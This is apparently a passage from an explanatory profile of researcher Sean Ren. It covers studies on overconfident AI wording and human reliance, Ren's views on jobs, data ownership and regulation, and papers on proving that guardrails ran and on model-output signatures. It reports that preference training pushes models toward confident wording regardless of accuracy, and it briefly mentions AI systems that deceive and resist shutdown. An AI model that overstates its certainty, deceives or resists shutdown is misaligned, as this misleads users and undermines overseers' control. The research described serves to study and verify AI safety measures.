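The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. *Rel-A.I.* (2024), a follow-up by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues including Ren, reports three experiments with 50 people in each. People relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure", about five percentage points more when the assistant usually sounded doubtful than when it usually sounded certain. They also relied on such phrases more for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%).

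Friendly greetings had a smaller effect, increasing reliance by 1.7% on average. The abstract also reports that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. That figure compares participants with different opinions of the same assistant, so it doesn't show that a greeting, or even the impression of competence, caused the difference. The participants again saw no answers, so the experiments didn't test whether their reliance was misplaced. The results still suggest that developers can't prevent overreliance just by matching each phrase to a fixed probability.

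### Where the confident wording came from

*Relying on the Unreliable* traces much of the problem to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before this stage used uncertain wording more often than confident wording, while versions from after it used confident wording more often.

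The researchers gave an open reward model replies worded with different degrees of confidence. Plain statements got an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. They also searched the datasets of human choices used to train the model. Doubtful wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters apparently disliked doubt more than they liked certainty.

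The difference in the human data is small, and raters may have rejected some of the texts that expressed doubt because they were vague or wrong. That is less likely to explain the reward model's scores, because the researchers varied only the wording.

Ren co-authored *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that raters also disagreed with one another on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, mostly because their tastes differed or the prompts were unclear. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly in these cases as when raters agreed, so a language model trained with them may learn to give answers that suit only one side when people disagree.

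### Measuring how often models guess

The models in these studies are now old, so the results don't show how often current models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this in newer models. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

A low rate means that a model declines most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it can still give more wrong answers than a model with a higher rate. For example, a model that fails on 100 out of 1,000 questions and guesses on 60% of those gives 60 wrong answers, while one that fails on 600 and guesses on only 20% gives 120. The test also doesn't cover how a model words its guesses, and people may well take plainly stated guesses as confident, as Zhou's participants did.

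## What has Ren said in public about jobs, data ownership and trust?

Since 2024, Ren has spoken publicly mostly about who profits from AI and how outsiders can check its developers' claims. He made most of these statements as chief executive of Sahara AI, which sells the solution he recommends.

### General intelligence and jobs

In his February 2024 interview with Ballon, Ren said that people who build language systems ultimately want artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses humans at tasks. He didn't predict when anyone would achieve it. He hoped AI would help educate people with limited access to resources, but he found its effect on employment "scarier". He expected it to replace some customer service and sales work, which would make businesses more efficient and put many people out of work.

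Later in 2024, on the podcast The Tech Optimist, Ren said this worry had led him to start the company. In 2022 he had told Tyler Zhou, his future co-founder, that AI models were no longer toys and that companies could use them to replace people. In an undated opinion article for Blockworks, *AI has a monopoly on power and privacy. Blockchain fixes this*, he wrote that the labour market as we know it "could eventually implode".

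He sounded calmer on 20 May 2025, in the first episode of Sahara AI's *AMA* (2025), a series of live discussions about AI agents (systems that plan and take actions towards a goal). He expected people to hand boring tasks to agents and create more interesting tasks to do with their help. He thought jobs that involve physical contact with the world would be hard to replace. He also suggested a new job for people, as moderators who would monitor agents and prevent problems.

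Ren gave no figures for any of this. Some people may depend on boring tasks for their living. His case for moderators rests on agents having trouble staying on track, so demand for moderators could shrink as agents improve. He partly allowed for this, saying the arrangement would last until "some other disruptive changes happen".

He was also cautious about what agents could do. On 28 May, in the second episode of Sahara AI's *AMA* (2025), he said they handled narrow tasks such as summarizing an article but gave inconsistent results on a request like "find the house for me", which leaves out most of what the buyer wants. A week earlier he had said trading agents were at least a year away from acting sensibly on a vague instruction to invest $10,000.

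In 2026 Ren's company launched Sorin, a trading agent. According to Bloomingbit, it trades the top 200 tokens built on a common Ethereum standard and takes instructions in ordinary language. Ren said Sorin builds "a living model of each user's goals and interests". The launch doesn't show whether Sorin invests well, and in May 2025 Ren had pointed out that nobody had a good way to compare such agents.

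### Who should own the data?

Ren argues for data ownership on grounds of both fairness and the quality of AI. He told Ballon that people who use ChatGPT for free are also giving it their knowledge for free, and that if the resulting system later takes their jobs, they will own no part of it. He therefore wants people to own the data they give AI and to be rewarded for it. In May 2025 he said that model developers earn high salaries while the people who supply data and feedback "get nothing in return". That is too sweeping, since AI companies pay some data labelers, but it fits ordinary users better.

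Ren's other argument, which doesn't depend on fairness, is that people without control over their personal data will eventually stop sharing it, and AI will then be unable to adapt to them. He made this argument on The Tech Optimist. In Blockworks he applied the same reasoning to companies, which might share their specialized data if they could charge for access. He discussed ownership again in August 2025 on The AI Forecast podcast, in *The AI Ownership Crisis with Sean Ren*, an episode about the few companies that control AI's data and infrastructure.

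His remedy is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and that is hard to alter. As he describes it, the system would work in four steps:

1. When people create a dataset, the blockchain records them as its co-owners.
2. When a developer trains a model on the dataset, the blockchain links the two, and it later adds anyone whose feedback improves the model.
3. When someone builds an agent or application on the model, the blockchain adds another link.
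4. When a customer pays for the application, software follows the links backwards and divides the money among the contributors.

Ren also wants people to be able to keep their data on their own devices and withdraw access to it. To support this, Sahara AI planned to let users train a small add-on to an open model with their own data, without sending the data to anyone else.

He calls this approach decentralized AI, which he defines as giving control back to the owners of data and models. In Blockworks, he proposed that participants also run the network's computers and validate its records. That would spread control of those records, but the article doesn't explain how hundreds of co-owners would settle disputes or decide what a model may be used for.

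### What the record can't settle

A blockchain makes an entry hard to change later, but it doesn't check whether the entry is correct. If a contributor registers a biography that wrongly gives Al Capone's birth year as 1888, the blockchain will keep a permanent, accurate record of who supplied the date, but it won't detect the error. Someone could also register another person's writing as their own. Ren's article calls for ways to confirm the integrity and ownership of data, which would have to be done before or alongside the recording.

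Dividing the money is harder. Suppose three people supply 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples to a translation model and share $300. Paying by the number of examples gives them $180, $90 and $30. But the 1,000 examples may be the only ones in a rare language, and so the most valuable.

A developer could instead remove each person's data in turn and pay according to how much worse the model gets. But if two people supplied the same useful examples, removing either person's copy changes nothing, so neither gets paid. The blockchain would execute either rule as written. In May 2025, Ren described fair, automatic distribution as a research problem that Sahara AI and others were still working on.

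Contributors who are paid in tokens also risk a fall in the tokens' value. Sahara AI said in a sponsored article (2026) that its token, SAHARA, will be used to pay for agents and AI assets on its platform. On 9 June 2026, BanklessTimes' *Sahara AI's SAHARA Token Plunges 60% Amid Sudden Market Volatility* (2026) reported that the token had briefly lost about 60% of its value before stabilizing near $0.0159. A fall of that size would reduce $100 worth of tokens to $40. The company could reduce this risk by setting prices in dollars or letting people convert their earnings immediately, but contributors' share could still be unfair.

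Ren has a direct financial interest in this approach. On The Tech Optimist he announced that Sahara AI had raised a total of $43 million from backers including the venture firms Pantera Capital and Polychain Capital and the crypto investor Binance Labs. The sponsored article claims more than 40 business clients and tens of millions of dollars in revenue, mainly from data services and custom agents. Those sales show demand for the company's services, but not that contributors earn a fair share through a blockchain. The article says that a marketplace with automatic revenue sharing is already running, but doesn't say how much anyone has earned from it.

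The full blockchain has also taken longer than Ren expected. In 2024 he planned to move it from a test version to a public one late that year or the next. A September 2025 roadmap from Sahara AI (2025) still listed the move as upcoming, and the 2026 article gave its timing as the fourth quarter of 2026 or later.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Ren made his clearest call for regulation on 28 May 2025, when a listener asked how to stop agents from manipulating people or spreading misinformation. He said this was very hard, and that governments should set basic rules for tracing the source of AI-generated content. He added that Sahara AI was trying to mark every stage from the dataset to the finished text, so that people could trace a harmful output to its origin. Tracing could help assign responsibility, but people can still believe a false story when they know its source.

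In the same discussion he said that warm, empathetic wording makes people trust an AI's answer more easily, whether or not it is correct. He called the effect "pretty significant" and attributed the finding to a paper led by Kaitlyn Zhou, apparently *Rel-A.I.* In that study, though, friendly greetings had only a small effect, and participants never saw the answers.

Ren closed by saying that, compared with improving what agents can do, safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) are "equally, if not more, important." He didn't say how companies should split money or time between them.

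Ren comes closest to taking a position on catastrophic risk in the Blockworks article. He listed four kinds of danger that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has identified: malicious use, such as engineering a pandemic; a race in which companies or countries take unacceptable risks; accidents and theft within organizations; and AI systems that escape human control. He wrote that regulation and good governance "can contain many of these risks". For malicious use, he suggested restricting what people can ask and access, and holding developers accountable in court. For systems that escape control, he proposed only common sense and a safety-conscious approach, which is not much of an answer to a danger that he described as including deception and resistance to being shut down.

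He then turned to centralized power and the use of private data, which he thought those measures wouldn't address. In these interviews and articles he doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, say whether companies should pause development, or take a position on licensing advanced models.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Two technical projects that Ren co-authored deal with narrower claims that an outsider might want to check. The first concerns guardrails, which are separate checks on what an AI system receives or produces. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and someone using the system over the internet can't tell.

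*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that an AI agent used a guardrail. Xisen Jin, who also co-led the hate-speech study, led the work. Six of the seven authors, including Ren, list Sahara AI as an affiliation.

The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can report exactly which program it is running. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer then loads the private agent, which stays secret. After each reply, the hardware signs a document that contains the program's hash and a second one:

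d = Hash(x, r)

Here x is the user's message and r is the reply. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of the public code, and recalculates d. If all three checks pass, the declared guardrail ran when the agent produced that reply. The user has to trust the company that provides the hardware, which was Amazon in the trial, but doesn't need a blockchain or an outside auditor.

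The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the checks caught every change. This confirms that the system works as designed, though the changes were simple and did not amount to a sustained attack.

They also measured the delay with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, looked for unsafe content, and the other, Loki, checked facts using web searches.

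| Task | Ordinary server | With proof | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply (safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply (fact test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average added delay of 34%, although the four figures in the table average about 30%. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as a basic one.

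The researchers warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. In their own test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged as unsafe were safe. A dishonest developer may also be able to defeat a guardrail that ran exactly as claimed. The researchers advise users to insist on guardrails that experts have tested and recommended, which means trusting the experts' judgement as well as the hardware.

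### Tracing an output to its model

The second project is about identifying which model produced an output. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) found a way to do this from the model's numbers. Matthew Finlayson was the first author, and the work came mainly from the group of Swabha Swayamdipta, Ren's colleague at USC. Tang reports that the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations chose the paper for an oral presentation, an honour given to about 1% of submissions.

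Before choosing each word or piece of a word, a language model gives every candidate a score. In simplified form, its last steps are:

u = x / (length of x)

scores = A·u + b

Here x is a list of numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and training has fixed A and b. The first step gives every list a length of 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The second step stretches, turns and shifts the sphere into an ellipse.

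A two-number example shows how the check works. If x is (3, 4), its length is 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose A doubles the first number and b is zero. The scores are then (1.2, 0.8), and every pair of scores from this model satisfies:

(first score / 2)² + (second score)² = 1

For (1.2, 0.8), the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For (1.2, 0.9), it is 1.17, so those scores came from a different source. The ellipses of real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an output from one model is extremely unlikely to fall on another model's ellipse. In tests on four open models, the model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

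An impostor would first have to work out the ellipse. With d dimensions, this takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, calculating the larger model's ellipse with their method would then take thousands of years. These figures depend on currently known methods, and the researchers say the protection is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

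They imagine a law that makes AI companies give their ellipses to a third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether its model did. The check needs the probabilities behind the words, so a screenshot of the text wouldn't be enough. When they wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to these probabilities, and only for a few models. The signature also covers each step separately, so it doesn't prove that a whole passage came from one conversation. Any change to the model's final layer can erase it. Anyone who holds the ellipse could also fabricate outputs, so both sides would have to trust the third party.

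In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) remove the need for probabilities by using only the order in which a model ranks the possible next words. This works because each model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. In a toy example with seven words and three dimensions, the model could produce only 352 of the 5,040 orders. They proved that building a substitute final layer that allows the same set of orders is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

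A company would still have to reveal a long ranking. In the case they tested, it took the top 2,481 entries to tell one version of the Olmo 3 model from another. Their proof also covers only copying a model's final layer. For both kinds of signature, it is still an open question whether someone could fake a single output without copying that layer.
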